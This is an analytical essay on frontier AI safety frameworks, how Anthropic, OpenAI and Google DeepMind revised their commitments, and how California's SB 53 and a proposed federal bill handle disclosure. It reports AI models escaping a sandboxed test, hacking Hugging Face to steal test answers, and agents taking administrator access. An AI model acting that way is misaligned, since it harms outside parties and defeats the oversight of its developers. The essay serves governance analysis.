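Two releases in the spring of 2025 were harder to judge. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March and published a model card about three weeks later. Google said the first release was experimental and that a card would follow when the model became generally available. In April, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card, saying it was not a frontier model and didn't need one.

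Both companies had signed the White House pledge on public reporting, but the July 2023 version covered only models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier". OpenAI already had stronger reasoning models when it released GPT-4.1, so its explanation fits that wording. The explanation is less satisfying for businesses that built products on GPT-4.1, because they had as much reason to want its test results as those of a more powerful model.

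Google's explanation, that Gemini 2.5 Pro was "experimental", is weaker, because Google had introduced it as its most capable model and people were using it. In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking the Seoul pledge, which also called for public transparency. Neither pledge set a deadline for reports, so Google could reply that it had only been slow. But the delay made the report much less useful, because people need safety information most when they are deciding whether to use a model. California's law now requires developers to publish the report by the time they deploy the model.

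### Anthropic's pause commitment

The best-known promise in the field was in the first version of Anthropic's policy, from September 2023. Anthropic committed to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its ability to build them outstripped its ability to make them safe. It also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause. The only exception was an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state racing towards catastrophe, and Anthropic would consult governments before invoking this exception. A footnote added that if other companies' models posed a catastrophic risk, that did "not mean it is acceptable for ours to".

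In its statement *Responsible Capability Scaling*, Anthropic welcomed the British government's interest in such policies. It called the pause commitment perhaps the most notable aspect of its own policy and said it was adopting the policy "unilaterally".

Version 2.0, released in October 2024, allowed the excuse that the earlier footnote had ruled out. GovAI notes that a new clause let Anthropic lower its safeguards if another developer was about to pass one of its thresholds without equivalent protections. Anthropic would then have to press the US government to regulate the risk. This clause was also in a footnote, and the opening of the May 2025 version still described the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" dangerous models without adequate safeguards. Version 3.0 removed that language on 24 February 2026.

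#### Anthropic's explanation

Anthropic gave several reasons. Its thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous. Its models now passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but those tests couldn't show that the risk was high. It had supported a long laboratory trial of the risk, but the results remained unclear. Such trials also take so long that more powerful models are available before the results are in.

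Anthropic had also hoped that governments would act as the dangers became clearer, but they had moved slowly. It could not meet the strictest security standards alone. RAND, whose scale Anthropic uses, describes the scale's highest level as currently impossible. Anthropic could have defined its future standards loosely enough to pass, but it thought this would defeat the policy's purpose.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, put more emphasis on competition. According to Futurism, he told *TIME* that "it wouldn't actually help anyone for us to stop training AI models" if rivals were racing ahead.

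Ambiguous tests are a good reason to rewrite the thresholds but a poor reason to drop the promise to stop, because a company that can't tell whether its model is dangerous has, if anything, more cause to be careful. The case for dropping the promise therefore depends on competition. That argument may be right, but Anthropic knew about competitors in 2023, when it wrote the footnote rejecting the argument.

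#### Was it a broken promise?

Many close observers think Anthropic broke a promise when it revised its policy, according to Mowshowitz in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, replied in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy and had said it might do so if other developers didn't make similar commitments. He accepted that people had easily got the impression that Anthropic had made a binding promise to pause, and that "Anthropic is responsible for that". A critic commenting on the post argued that Anthropic had plainly presented the policy as unconditional, and recalled that its employees had never described the policy as depending on what other companies did.

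On the public evidence, Anthropic revised the promise rather than breaking it. The 2023 policy allowed changes with the board's approval, and nobody has shown that the company trained or released a model that the policy in force at the time prohibited. But this is a weak defence, because a promise to pause is meant to bind the company later, when it has more to lose by pausing. If the company can withdraw the promise at that point, outsiders get very little assurance from it. Anthropic also said in the 2023 policy that it expected most updates to be incremental, and this one was not.

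The timing of the rewrite adds to the doubt. On 10 February 2026, two weeks earlier, Anthropic wrote that it was becoming hard to rule out that its models had crossed a threshold for automating AI research, though it had decided that its newest model, Claude Opus 4.6, had not. Crossing the threshold would have required the company to make a full written case that it had dealt with the risk of models pursuing their own goals. Version 3.0 removed both the threshold and the requirement. Anthropic still published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6, and it wrote in the revised policy that the situation it feared, in which a careful developer pauses while others race ahead, had not yet arisen. It may have been planning ahead rather than trying to keep a particular launch on track.

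#### Smaller promises

Anthropic has admitted to breaking some minor promises. In October 2024, it reported finishing its latest round of tests three days after its three-month deadline. Some of the tests lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step before it answers. Anthropic judged the risk minimal, began tracking the gaps in elicitation and extended the deadline to six months. It argued that rushing makes tests worse, which is reasonable, although it added three months to the deadline after missing it by only three days.

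More troubling is that Anthropic's ASL-3 security standard no longer covers sophisticated insiders. It had previously excluded only insiders working for a state. Anthropic widened the exclusion on 14 May 2025, the same month it first activated its ASL-3 safeguards, and called the change a minor revision. Few people would accept that description if Alder lowered its filter target in launch week.

Another early promise is hard to assess. Anthropic said in 2023 that before it first trained a model that needed ASL-3, it would define the dangerous abilities for the next level, ASL-4, and the tests for them. It added thresholds beyond ASL-3 in March 2025, two months before activating the ASL-3 safeguards. The public doesn't know when training reached the ASL-3 level, so it can't tell whether the thresholds came in time. Anthropic had also replaced the 2023 policy before adding them.

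### Revisions at OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI's first framework, from December 2023, rated the risk that remained after safeguards as low, medium, high or critical. OpenAI could release a model only if that risk was medium or lower, and could keep developing it only if the risk was high or lower. The April 2025 version replaced this scale with a test of whether safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. The two rules might lead to the same decision, but the old one required OpenAI to publish a rating that outsiders could dispute.

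The new version also dropped persuasion as a tracked risk. OpenAI said it would handle persuasion through its usage rules and its instructions for model behavior. OpenAI also dropped its promise to repeat its tests whenever effective computing power doubled, which helps explain why SaferAI gave it a zero for testing frequency. The same revision introduced OpenAI's exception for rivals' conduct.

Google DeepMind's first framework, from May 2024, said that if a model reached a warning level before safeguards were ready, the company would pause development or deployment, or take further measures such as more precise tests. Because of those alternatives, it was never a firm promise to pause. In version 2.0, Google added that its adoption of the framework's measures might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. Like Anthropic, it argued that safeguards do much less good if only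 one company has them. The Future of Life Institute judges that Google has "effectively voided" its earlier pause commitments.

All three companies have also used revisions to strengthen or clarify parts of their frameworks:

| Version | Tightened or clarified | Loosened |
|---|---|---|
| **Anthropic 2.0**, October 2024 | New capability thresholds and internal checks | Tests every six months instead of three; wider exception for rivals' conduct |
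| **Anthropic 2.1**, March 2025 | New threshold for helping state weapons programmes; separate thresholds for two levels of AI research | None clear |
| **Anthropic 2.2**, May 2025 | None clear | More insiders excluded from the security standard |
| **Anthropic 3.0**, February 2026 | Risk Reports, roadmap, some outside review | Pause commitment dropped; stricter security became advice to the industry; nuclear and radiological weapons removed |
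| **Anthropic 3.1 to 3.4**, April to July 2026 | Clearer AI research threshold; trust can demand outside review | Possibly the AI research threshold, which now requires a faster overall pace |
| **OpenAI 2**, April 2025 | More specific definitions of High and Critical | Scale for remaining risk, persuasion and regular retesting dropped; exception for rivals' conduct |
| **Google DeepMind 2.0**, February 2025 | Recommended security levels for each threshold; section on deceptive models | Adoption may depend on other developers |
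| **Google DeepMind 3.0**, September 2025 | Manipulation, misalignment and in-house use added | Vaguer threshold for AI research |
| **Google DeepMind 3.1**, April 2026 | Earlier tier of tracked levels; higher security for misuse risks | None clear |

All three companies added the exceptions for rivals' conduct to their frameworks between October 2024 and April 2025. Together, these exceptions weaken the frameworks more than each would alone, because if one company lowers its safeguards, the other two may have grounds to lower theirs, and the first can then cite them to justify its own change. A Future of Life Institute reviewer wrote that Anthropic's 2026 retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". That retreat can't have caused the exceptions that Anthropic's rivals had adopted a year earlier, but Anthropic's 2024 footnote might have made them easier to defend.

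### Did all three walk back their commitments?

In *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a US advocacy group that wants binding federal standards, argues that each of the three leading developers has "walked back or worked around" its safety commitments in the past two years. ARI's longer blueprint, *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, objects that developers can revise their commitments "at will". Neither document gives examples.

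The record mostly supports the claim that companies walked back their voluntary promises. Anthropic walked back the most, because it had promised the most and dropped its central commitment. OpenAI weakened several specific rules. Google's case is the least clear, because its original wording already allowed alternatives to a pause. Google did work around a promise by calling Gemini 2.5 Pro "experimental". That description fits OpenAI's handling of GPT-4.1 less well, because the White House pledge probably never covered that model.

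ARI leaves out the changes in the other direction, and its phrase makes revising a promise sound like evading one. But it is right that no external standard prevented the changes. Rost (2026) makes the same point about Anthropic's May 2025 revision in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, arguing that no outside body could object, demand a justification or impose consequences. He judges that the companies' voluntary commitments fail four of six tests drawn from political theory, including accountability. These are one analyst's ratings, and the tests concern how the system is set up, so a company could keep every promise and still fail them.

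### What the promises achieved

Voluntary disclosure began more than two years before California's law took effect and gave legislators working examples to copy. Although Rost is critical, he grants that these companies invested more in safety infrastructure than any law required.

There is also some evidence that the promises changed what companies did. Anthropic says it developed better filters for chemical and biological weapons to meet its own ASL-3 standard, and other companies have since adopted similar ones. This is the company's own account, but the filters exist, and version 3.0 of the policy kept them. OpenAI's pause of some internal work on Astra in August 2026 is another example. Both promises had a trigger that staff could recognise and a response that the company could bear, whereas Anthropic's pledge to pause could have made it lose its place at the frontier.

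A company can also revise its framework because it has learned something. Anthropic's early thresholds were ambiguous, and a company that could never correct its thresholds would be stuck with bad tests. A change is easier to accept as learning when the company explains what it learned and replaces the old rule with one about as demanding. The clearer definition of the AI research threshold in version 3.1 meets both conditions. The removal of the pause commitment meets them only in part, because the Risk Reports Anthropic introduced alongside it give the public more information about the danger but do not oblige the company to stop.

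Companies also sometimes disclose failures that no outsider could have found, as Anthropic did when it reported that its tests were three days late. A reader who counts admitted breaches will therefore think worse of a candid company than of one that admits none because it never checks. Until outsiders can inspect the records, companies will have a reason to stay quiet.

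## What has mandatory disclosure changed so far?

The most visible result of the laws so far is that Anthropic and OpenAI have each written a new framework for legal compliance and kept their older, better-known policy as a voluntary one. California can penalise a large developer for breaking its published framework, so whether the state can enforce a commitment depends largely on which document contains it.

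### The compliance frameworks

#### OpenAI

OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework in May 2026, more than four months after SB 53 took effect. The 20-page document serves as both the framework California requires and the public summary the EU's Code calls for. In its announcement, OpenAI wrote that the older Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks.

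| | Frontier Governance Framework (legal) | Preparedness Framework (voluntary) |
|---|---|---|
| **Harm that counts** | More than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from one incident | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage |
| **Risks** | Cyberattacks, weapons, manipulation, loss of control | Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, AI self-improvement |
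| **Levels** | Three tiers, but none for manipulation | High and Critical |
| **Response at the top level** | No release until the remaining risk is acceptable | No further development until OpenAI has specified suitable safeguards |
| **In-house models** | "In some cases", for the risk that a model gets round oversight | Agents that represent a substantial increase in capability |
| **Outside experts** | OpenAI "may" consult them | When OpenAI judges it warranted and testers are available |
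| **Changes** | Changelog with justifications within 30 days | Leadership decides; yearly review |

OpenAI's compliance framework covers more dangers than its voluntary framework and includes much smaller disasters, but it requires less of OpenAI when a danger appears. Its top cyber tier closely matches the voluntary framework's Critical level, at which OpenAI has promised to halt development. The compliance framework has no such rule and no list of safeguards for each tier. OpenAI says only that it will not deploy a model with unacceptable risk unless it adds measures that "sufficiently minimize risk".

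The promise to halt, the strictest in any of the three companies' frameworks, appears to have stayed optional. But OpenAI writes that its voluntary and mandatory documents "together describe" its practices, and it refers readers to the voluntary one for details of its governance. A lawyer could therefore argue that the promise is binding, and a court might treat parts of the voluntary document as part of the mandatory one.

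Some of the newly enforceable promises are firm. OpenAI says that it encrypts model weights, screens staff, and will assess the framework at least once every 12 months, all of which an investigator with access to the company's records could check. The section on loss of control is much less firm. OpenAI describes its tiers as "exploratory", except those for AI self-improvement, and warns that they may change substantially.

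#### Anthropic

Anthropic was the first major AI company to explain how it would comply with SB 53, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). Anthropic says its Frontier Compliance Framework covers cyberattacks, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, sabotage by AI, and loss of control, and sets tiers for judging how capable a model is. This fills a gap in its Responsible Scaling Policy, which has no threshold for cyberattacks or nuclear weapons.

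The Responsible Scaling Policy remains voluntary. SB 53 covers its Risk Reports, outside reviews and two conditional promises to delay development only if they also appear in the compliance framework.

When Anthropic introduced the new framework in December 2025, it argued that the law would ensure that companies' transparency practices "can't be abandoned quietly later". Two months later it dropped its promise to pause. This was consistent with its argument, since a pause is not a transparency practice and Anthropic announced the change openly. But the law gave nobody grounds to object, because the promise was in Anthropic's voluntary policy. Even if Anthropic had moved the promise to the framework required by law, California law would have required only the new text and a justification.

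Changes to Anthropic's voluntary policy are also easier to check than changes to its compliance framework. In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) collected every public version of twelve companies' frameworks that could still be found. Anthropic's compliance framework went through four versions between December 2025 and July 2026, and the company has withdrawn the first three. A changelog lists what Anthropic says it changed, but readers can't compare the texts. For its voluntary policy, Anthropic has published a marked-up copy of every revision since version 2.2. California requires a company to publish the modified framework, but apparently not to keep the old one online.

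#### Google DeepMind

Google does not appear to have written a separate document for California. If its Frontier Safety Framework also serves as the one the law requires, the state can enforce the kind of promises that Google's rivals have kept voluntary. But there may be less to enforce than that suggests. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside commentary, finds that the new governance section is thin and that the framework still relies on internal judgement.

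Google added that section in April 2026, in its first version since SB 53 took effect. SB 53 requires a description of internal governance, so it may have prompted the addition. But the EU's Code asks for something similar, and Google might have added the section without either.

### Has the law encouraged vague promises?

OpenAI wrote two frameworks that cover many of the same dangers, so comparing them is a rough way to test the concern that California's approach rewards vague wording.

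The thresholds are about equally specific in the two documents, but the responses are much vaguer in the legal one. A cautious lawyer would produce roughly this, since a response commits the company to do something, while a threshold only describes a model.

That comparison supports the objection, but the law can't take all the blame. OpenAI adopted the phrase "sufficiently minimize" in April 2025, five months before Newsom signed SB 53, and SaferAI was already giving low grades to frameworks that no US law required. The fine is also too small to explain much. Suppose Alder's lawyers think that a precise promise has a one-in-five chance of leading to California's maximum penalty for one violation:

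$$0.2 \times \$1\text{ million} = \$200{,}000$$

A company with $10 billion in revenue is very unlikely to redraft its safety policy to save $200,000. It might do so to avoid bad publicity or a larger lawsuit, but breaking a voluntary promise can also lead to both.

Zhu found that 75 per cent of the changes traced between successive versions of the frameworks weakened or removed a commitment, but the revisions began before the laws, so this figure can't show what the laws caused. Zhu also counts a commitment as weakened if it was strengthened in some ways and weakened in others. An AI system did the first round of coding, and no second person coded the texts independently.

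When companies described revisions to their safety frameworks, they did not clearly identify 64 per cent of the material changes. The share was 70 per cent for weakened commitments and 52 per cent for strengthened ones. SB 53 requires a company to justify material changes to its framework, but the company can do so in general terms without listing each commitment it has weakened.

#### The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute

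A dispute in February 2026 over GPT-5.3-Codex, which OpenAI treated as High for cybersecurity, showed how much a company can benefit from an unclear clause. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, that rating calls for several protections, including safeguards against misalignment when the company uses a model on a large scale in-house. These safeguards are meant to catch a model that deceives its users, sabotages safety research or hides what it can do.

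The Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, read the clause literally. On that reading, the model's High rating required the safeguards, which OpenAI did not appear to have put in place before release. The group argued that OpenAI had broken its own framework and therefore California law.

According to *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026), OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only when high cyber ability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, meaning the ability to work independently for extended periods. It said GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown such autonomy. OpenAI conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had tried to clarify the point in the scorecard it published with the model.

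OpenAI's reading makes some sense. Safeguards against a model acting on its own matter most when the model can do so for a long time, and reading an unclear clause in light of its purpose is reasonable. But a model's scorecard is an odd place to settle what a framework means. If the extra condition was new, SB 53 would have required a revised framework and a published justification. OpenAI would have had little need to clarify the condition on launch day if the framework had always included it.

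OpenAI also admitted that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy and relied on substitute tests and the judgement of its own experts, including its Safety Advisory Group. On OpenAI's reading, the duty depended on an ability that nobody could measure well, and OpenAI decided whether the model had it. The Midas Project doubted OpenAI's conclusion because an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model already led global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. It added that OpenAI should have fixed the rules before the release if they were unclear, which is its best argument because it holds whichever reading is right.

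That month, the Attorney General's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation, and Nolan reported no ruling when she returned to the dispute in July. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* had warned in December 2025 that what counts as a violation of a company's own framework "remains legally unclear", and the dispute did not settle that question.

OpenAI might not need to argue today that the Preparedness Framework's clause about misalignment safeguards is ambiguous. In February, the Midas Project treated the framework as legally binding, and OpenAI responded by disputing what the clause meant. By July, after OpenAI had published a separate compliance framework that does not include the clause, Nolan was describing the Preparedness Framework as a voluntary commitment.

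#### The missing risk tiers

The Midas Project's next complaint, in September, concerned the compliance framework itself and alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53 at least three times in 2026. Nolan and Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, reported that OpenAI had published no risk tiers for the GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 or GPT-6 Astra, all of which it released after May.

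OpenAI said it was confident that it complied with the law. It had rated the models under its Preparedness Framework, and it said the compliance framework explained how those practices fit the regulations.

The omission makes little practical difference for cyberattacks, because OpenAI rated Astra Critical and comparing the two documents shows that this corresponds to tier 3. It matters more for loss of control, because the Preparedness Framework has no such category and so gives no rating to convert into a tier. OpenAI did publish alignment tests for Astra, weeks after OpenAI models had escaped a test environment, but the results don't show which of the three loss-of-control tiers the model had reached.

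It is less clear whether the omission was illegal. OpenAI says in its framework that it reviews the tiers when deciding whether to accept a risk, and that it publishes "details of these assessments" at launch. It does not plainly say that it will publish a tier for each model, and it uses the tiers only "where appropriate and practicable". SB 53 separately requires a summary of the catastrophic-risk assessments a company carried out under its framework. A scorecard with nothing on loss of control would probably not meet that requirement, but one with relevant tests and no tier might.

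This allegation complicates the argument about vagueness. Critics had something to check because the tiers are among the most specific parts of the compliance framework, and OpenAI's best defence is the qualifying phrases around them. A lawyer might therefore advise another developer to make its commitments less specific or to qualify them more.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the cyber abilities of GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable, unreleased model. The models escaped their isolated test environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face to steal the answers to the test. According to California, the attack lasted about two and a half days and involved hundreds of AI agents. OpenAI disclosed the attack on 21 July.

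#### Why SB 53 required no report

California said the Hugging Face attack did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold, according to *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). Three of the statute's four kinds of critical safety incident require actual harm. Nobody died in the attack, and no one has reported a billion dollars in damage.

The remaining kind, which covers deception, seems a closer fit. It excludes tests designed to provoke deception, but OpenAI's test was designed to measure hacking. The harder questions are whether breaking out through a software flaw counts as deception and whether the breakout showed a materially higher catastrophic risk.

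Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar breakouts within days, and these did not trigger the law either, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*. The public learned about all of the breakouts because the companies chose to disclose them, though OpenAI had less choice since Hugging Face already knew.

#### Had the models crossed the Critical threshold?

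Several safety experts thought OpenAI's models had crossed the threshold. Nolan (2026), in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has …*, quoted Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, as saying that "a plain reading" of the threshold would put the models past it. The models had worked independently over a weekend, tried different ways in and combined several previously unknown flaws.

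Johnston also noted that this could be disputed. One route to Critical requires a model to develop exploits "of all severity levels", and it was unclear whether the flaws used against Hugging Face were severe enough. A stricter reader might want to see a model take deep control of an operating system. The other route requires a model to carry out a new attack strategy against a well-protected target, given only a general goal, so it depends partly on how well protected Hugging Face was.

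OpenAI did not answer Nolan's questions about the threshold and said it was carrying out a thorough review. It rated Astra Critical in September, but that does not show whether the models in the July incident had already reached that level.

OpenAI voluntarily promised to halt development if a model reached a certain threshold. Its compliance framework for SB 53 has the same threshold but doesn't include the halt, so whether a model had reached the threshold mattered much less under the law than under the voluntary promise.

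#### The investigation and the lawsuit

California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, opened a formal investigation into the incident. His office served OpenAI with a subpoena at the end of September, about a month after announcing the investigation (California Attorney General's Office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). The office sued on 16 November (*It's the Golden State, not the Wild West*, 2026).

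The cover page of the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites two laws, neither of which is SB 53. One is the state's unfair competition law, which bans unlawful, unfair and deceptive business practices. The other, a section of the Civil Code, lets public officials act against a public nuisance, in this case the danger that OpenAI's testing allegedly poses to anyone who relies on a computer connected to the internet. The state could in principle cite a breach of SB 53 as an unlawful practice, but it can argue that OpenAI was unfair or deceptive without proving one.

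The state alleges that OpenAI knew its models could behave destructively, tested them without adequate safeguards, and ignored or missed signs in the weeks before the attack that agents had escaped. OpenAI has said it did not learn of the attack until Hugging Face told it days later. The complaint also describes later incidents, including one in which experimental agents gained administrator access to OpenAI's critical systems.

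Much of the case concerns the state's argument that OpenAI misled the public by describing its testing as closely monitored and securely contained. OpenAI's compliance framework contains a similar statement: "Model execution is sandboxed, with restricted egress by default." This means models run in an isolated environment with limited outgoing connections. The environment existed but failed, so the statement could be literally true and OpenAI could have complied with its framework. The unfair competition law is harder to satisfy, because a true statement can still mislead if it leaves readers thinking that the environment would contain the models.

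The state therefore does not need a statutory safety framework to hold a company to what it says. Even before SB 53, it could use a blog post, a scorecard or a voluntary policy if it could show that people were likely to be misled.

*California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reported that Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up profits from the risky ones. That could cost a large developer far more than SB 53's penalty of $1 million per violation.

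OpenAI replied that the suit seemed to single it out over a problem that every major AI laboratory had identified. It said that since the incident it had published detailed technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for identifying agents that depart from its instructions. Disclosures by Anthropic and Meta support OpenAI's point that the problem is shared, but they aren't evidence about whether OpenAI misled people about its own controls, and OpenAI made the improvements after the attack. No court has yet tested the state's allegations.

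### What the authorities have learned

California does not appear to have published a count of the critical safety incidents that companies have reported. The Office of Emergency Services must give the legislature anonymised summaries starting in January 2027. A low count would be hard to interpret, because it could mean that little went wrong or that events like the Hugging Face attack fell outside the definition of a critical safety incident.

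According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. That passage does not define losing control, so the total might mix serious attacks with brief lapses that harmed nobody. This is still the kind of figure an incident-reporting law should bring to light, but the Attorney General obtained it through an ordinary investigation.

The subpoena powers have limits too. The state complains that OpenAI answered with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen communications. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively and will continue to share information.

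The European Commission has had its enforcement powers only since August, which is a short time for a regulator to open and finish a case. It also does not have to make its requests for information public. Outsiders therefore have little basis for judging whether the powers have changed what companies do.

#### Checking compliance

Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) predicted that California would depend on media reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's own suspicions, because SB 53 offers no systematic way to verify compliance. The disputes so far fit that prediction. In both of its complaints, the Midas Project compared OpenAI's public documents with each other and told the press where they didn't match.

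Comparing a developer's documents can reveal a missing tier, but not whether a published tier is backed by adequate tests. If OpenAI had published a tier for loss of control without running adequate tests, its documents would have matched, and the Midas Project would have had no discrepancy to report. Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) makes a related criticism, that SB 53 provides "disclosure of intentions" when managing catastrophic risk would take demonstrated capabilities and verified compliance. The gap was partly deliberate, as the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection described the law as "very light-touch".

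#### Carnegie's assessment

The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, gives a more favourable account in *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 10 November 2026), which treats SB 53 mainly as a way to collect evidence. Governments may lock in bad rules if they regulate too early or leave the public exposed if they wait. SB 53 is meant to ease that choice by having companies design their own risk management and disclose the evidence for it. Officials check the companies' claims, and legislators later use what everyone has learned.

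On that view, loosely worded frameworks are less of a failure, because the law is meant first to show legislators what companies do. But the approach works only if the checking is done and the government receives the important evidence. Singer and colleagues conclude that California needs to strengthen its ability to evaluate AI, make sure the government gets enough information about serious incidents, and respond to the possibility of AI that fully automates AI research. The Hugging Face incident clearly illustrates the problem with incident reporting, because the state's disclosure law did not require OpenAI to report it.

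The report also identifies choices California still has to make, including which companies the policies should cover, how detailed frameworks should be and how officials should sort incoming information about incidents. Of these, the level of detail matters most for the problem of vague promises. SB 53 sets no minimum level of detail, so officials have little basis for demanding more.

One of the report's writers has since joined the Office of Emergency Services, another has joined Anthropic, and an adviser to the project has moved to OpenAI. The report is best read as informed advice from people who broadly support the approach, which, if anything, makes their doubts about incident reporting more persuasive.

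### What cannot yet be credited to the laws

The compliance frameworks are the easiest effect to attribute, because the companies say they wrote them for the laws. Parts of OpenAI's text can be traced to a particular law. Its figures of 50 deaths and $1 billion match California's. It also covers manipulation, which the EU's Code requires companies to assess but California's definition of catastrophic risk omits. Both regimes cover loss of control, so OpenAI could have included it because of either.

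Changes in what companies do are much harder to attribute to mandatory disclosure. OpenAI paused some internal work on Astra, extended its monitoring and tightened its test environments in the second half of 2026. It did so after the Hugging Face attack and after its own tests suggested that Astra might be Critical. SB 53 may have added some pressure, but it did not require those steps, and OpenAI had strong reasons to take them anyway.

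Anthropic's reason for introducing its Risk Reports is similarly unclear. The company introduced them in February 2026, less than two months after SB 53 took effect, in a policy it describes as voluntary. The dates are consistent with both an attempt to stay ahead of regulation and a replacement for the promise to pause that Anthropic dropped in the same revision, so the reports might be either.

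The laws also don't explain why scorecards are long, since Anthropic and OpenAI were publishing long ones before any law required them. Comparing how late the scorecards were for every major release before and after January 2026 would be a better test of whether SB 53's deadline changed anything, especially at companies that published less consistently.

The laws' deterrent effect is also unknown. California does not appear to have fined anyone under SB 53, so companies do not yet know how the state would count violations or interpret an ambiguous clause. The law could also have benefits that the public cannot see. An engineer might use the new anonymous channel to stop a bad release, or a manager might delay a model because a false statement would now be illegal. Neither the channel's reports nor the companies' summaries of in-house risk are public.

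## Who should set the standard, and who should check it?

Under SB 53, a developer writes its own safety standard, and nobody outside the company has to check whether it is any good. Most of the federal proposals would change this, and they differ mainly over who should set or check the standard.

Alder's plan to raise its cyber threshold to nine successes in ten illustrates four possible arrangements. Alder could keep the decision and just publish it. A private assessor could judge whether that threshold is adequate. The government could specify what every cyber threshold must allow for, such as weak testing. Or an official could order Alder to withdraw the model, whatever its threshold. A law can combine these arrangements, and the most detailed bill in Congress uses all four.

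### How far disclosure gets by itself

A reasonable argument for letting developers set the standard is that they know their models better than any official does. Legislators can also learn from companies trying different approaches, and the Carnegie report defends SB 53 on this ground. But a law that only requires disclosure relies on readers to punish developers for bad standards, and research on older disclosure laws gives little reason to expect that they will.

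In 1998, Los Angeles County began making restaurants display hygiene grades. *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (Jin and Leslie, 2003) found that inspection scores rose and hospital admissions for food-borne illness fell by 20 per cent. The case became a standard example of disclosure working. *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader, 2019) later found that a large salmonella outbreak had hit southern California before grading began. Other counties in the region, which had not changed their grading, showed the same improvement.

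Disclosure can also do harm. *Is More Information Better?* (Dranove, Kessler and colleagues, 2003) studied New York and Pennsylvania after both states began publishing death rates for heart-bypass surgery. Surgeons and hospitals shifted towards healthier patients, who were less likely to raise their published death rates, and sicker patients did worse.

AI is a harder case than restaurants or surgeons. Diners can avoid a restaurant with a C in the window, but a hospital that criminals attack with Alder's model may never have been Alder's customer, so it can't take its business elsewhere. Alder can also make its results look better more easily than a surgeon can, by giving its testers less time. Disclosure is more useful when someone outside the company sets the test and checks that the company ran it.

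### The FRONTIER Act

The *FRONTIER Act* (H.R. 9925, 2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would give most of that work to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security and to private assessors. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced it with four colleagues on 23 July (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026).

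#### Which companies owe what

The bill sorts developers into three tiers. A frontier developer has trained, or begun training, a model using more than 10^26 operations. A large frontier developer has also had more than $50 million in revenue over the past 36 months and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. A very large frontier developer has had more than $5 billion in revenue and more than $10 billion in spending over the same period. Developers in each tier also have the duties of the tiers below.

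Suppose Alder has two smaller rivals, Birch and Cedar, and each of the three has trained a model above the computing threshold. Birch sells a coding assistant. Cedar sells almost nothing because it wants to build a much more capable model first.

| | Alder | Birch | Cedar |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Revenue over 36 months** | $18 billion | $400 million | $20 million |
| **AI spending over 36 months** | $25 billion | $2.5 billion | $6 billion |
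| **Tier** | Very large | Large | Frontier only |
| **Scorecard when it deploys a model** | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| **Incident reports within 72 hours** | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| **Subject to emergency orders** | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| **Published framework** | Yes | Yes | No |
| **Yearly compliance audit** | Yes | Yes | No |
| **Quarterly summaries of in-house risk** | Yes | Yes | No |
| **Licensed assessor judging adequacy** | Yes | No | No |

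Birch would have much heavier duties than it does in California, where its revenue is too low to trigger them. Cedar spends more than twice as much as Birch but doesn't count as large, because a company has to pass both tests and Cedar fails the revenue test. If Cedar keeps its model in-house, it doesn't have to disclose anything to the public. Congress could close this gap by dropping the revenue test, as ARI's blueprint does. The blueprint would cover any company that trains a frontier model and spent at least $100 million on training in the past year.

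#### Who would set the standard

A framework under the bill covers nine matters that closely follow California's ten. The bill also adds an important duty for the Under Secretary, who must issue minimum requirements for frameworks within 180 days and review them every year. Alder would still propose its own threshold, but a rule could require it to include a safety margin or test with standard hacking tools.

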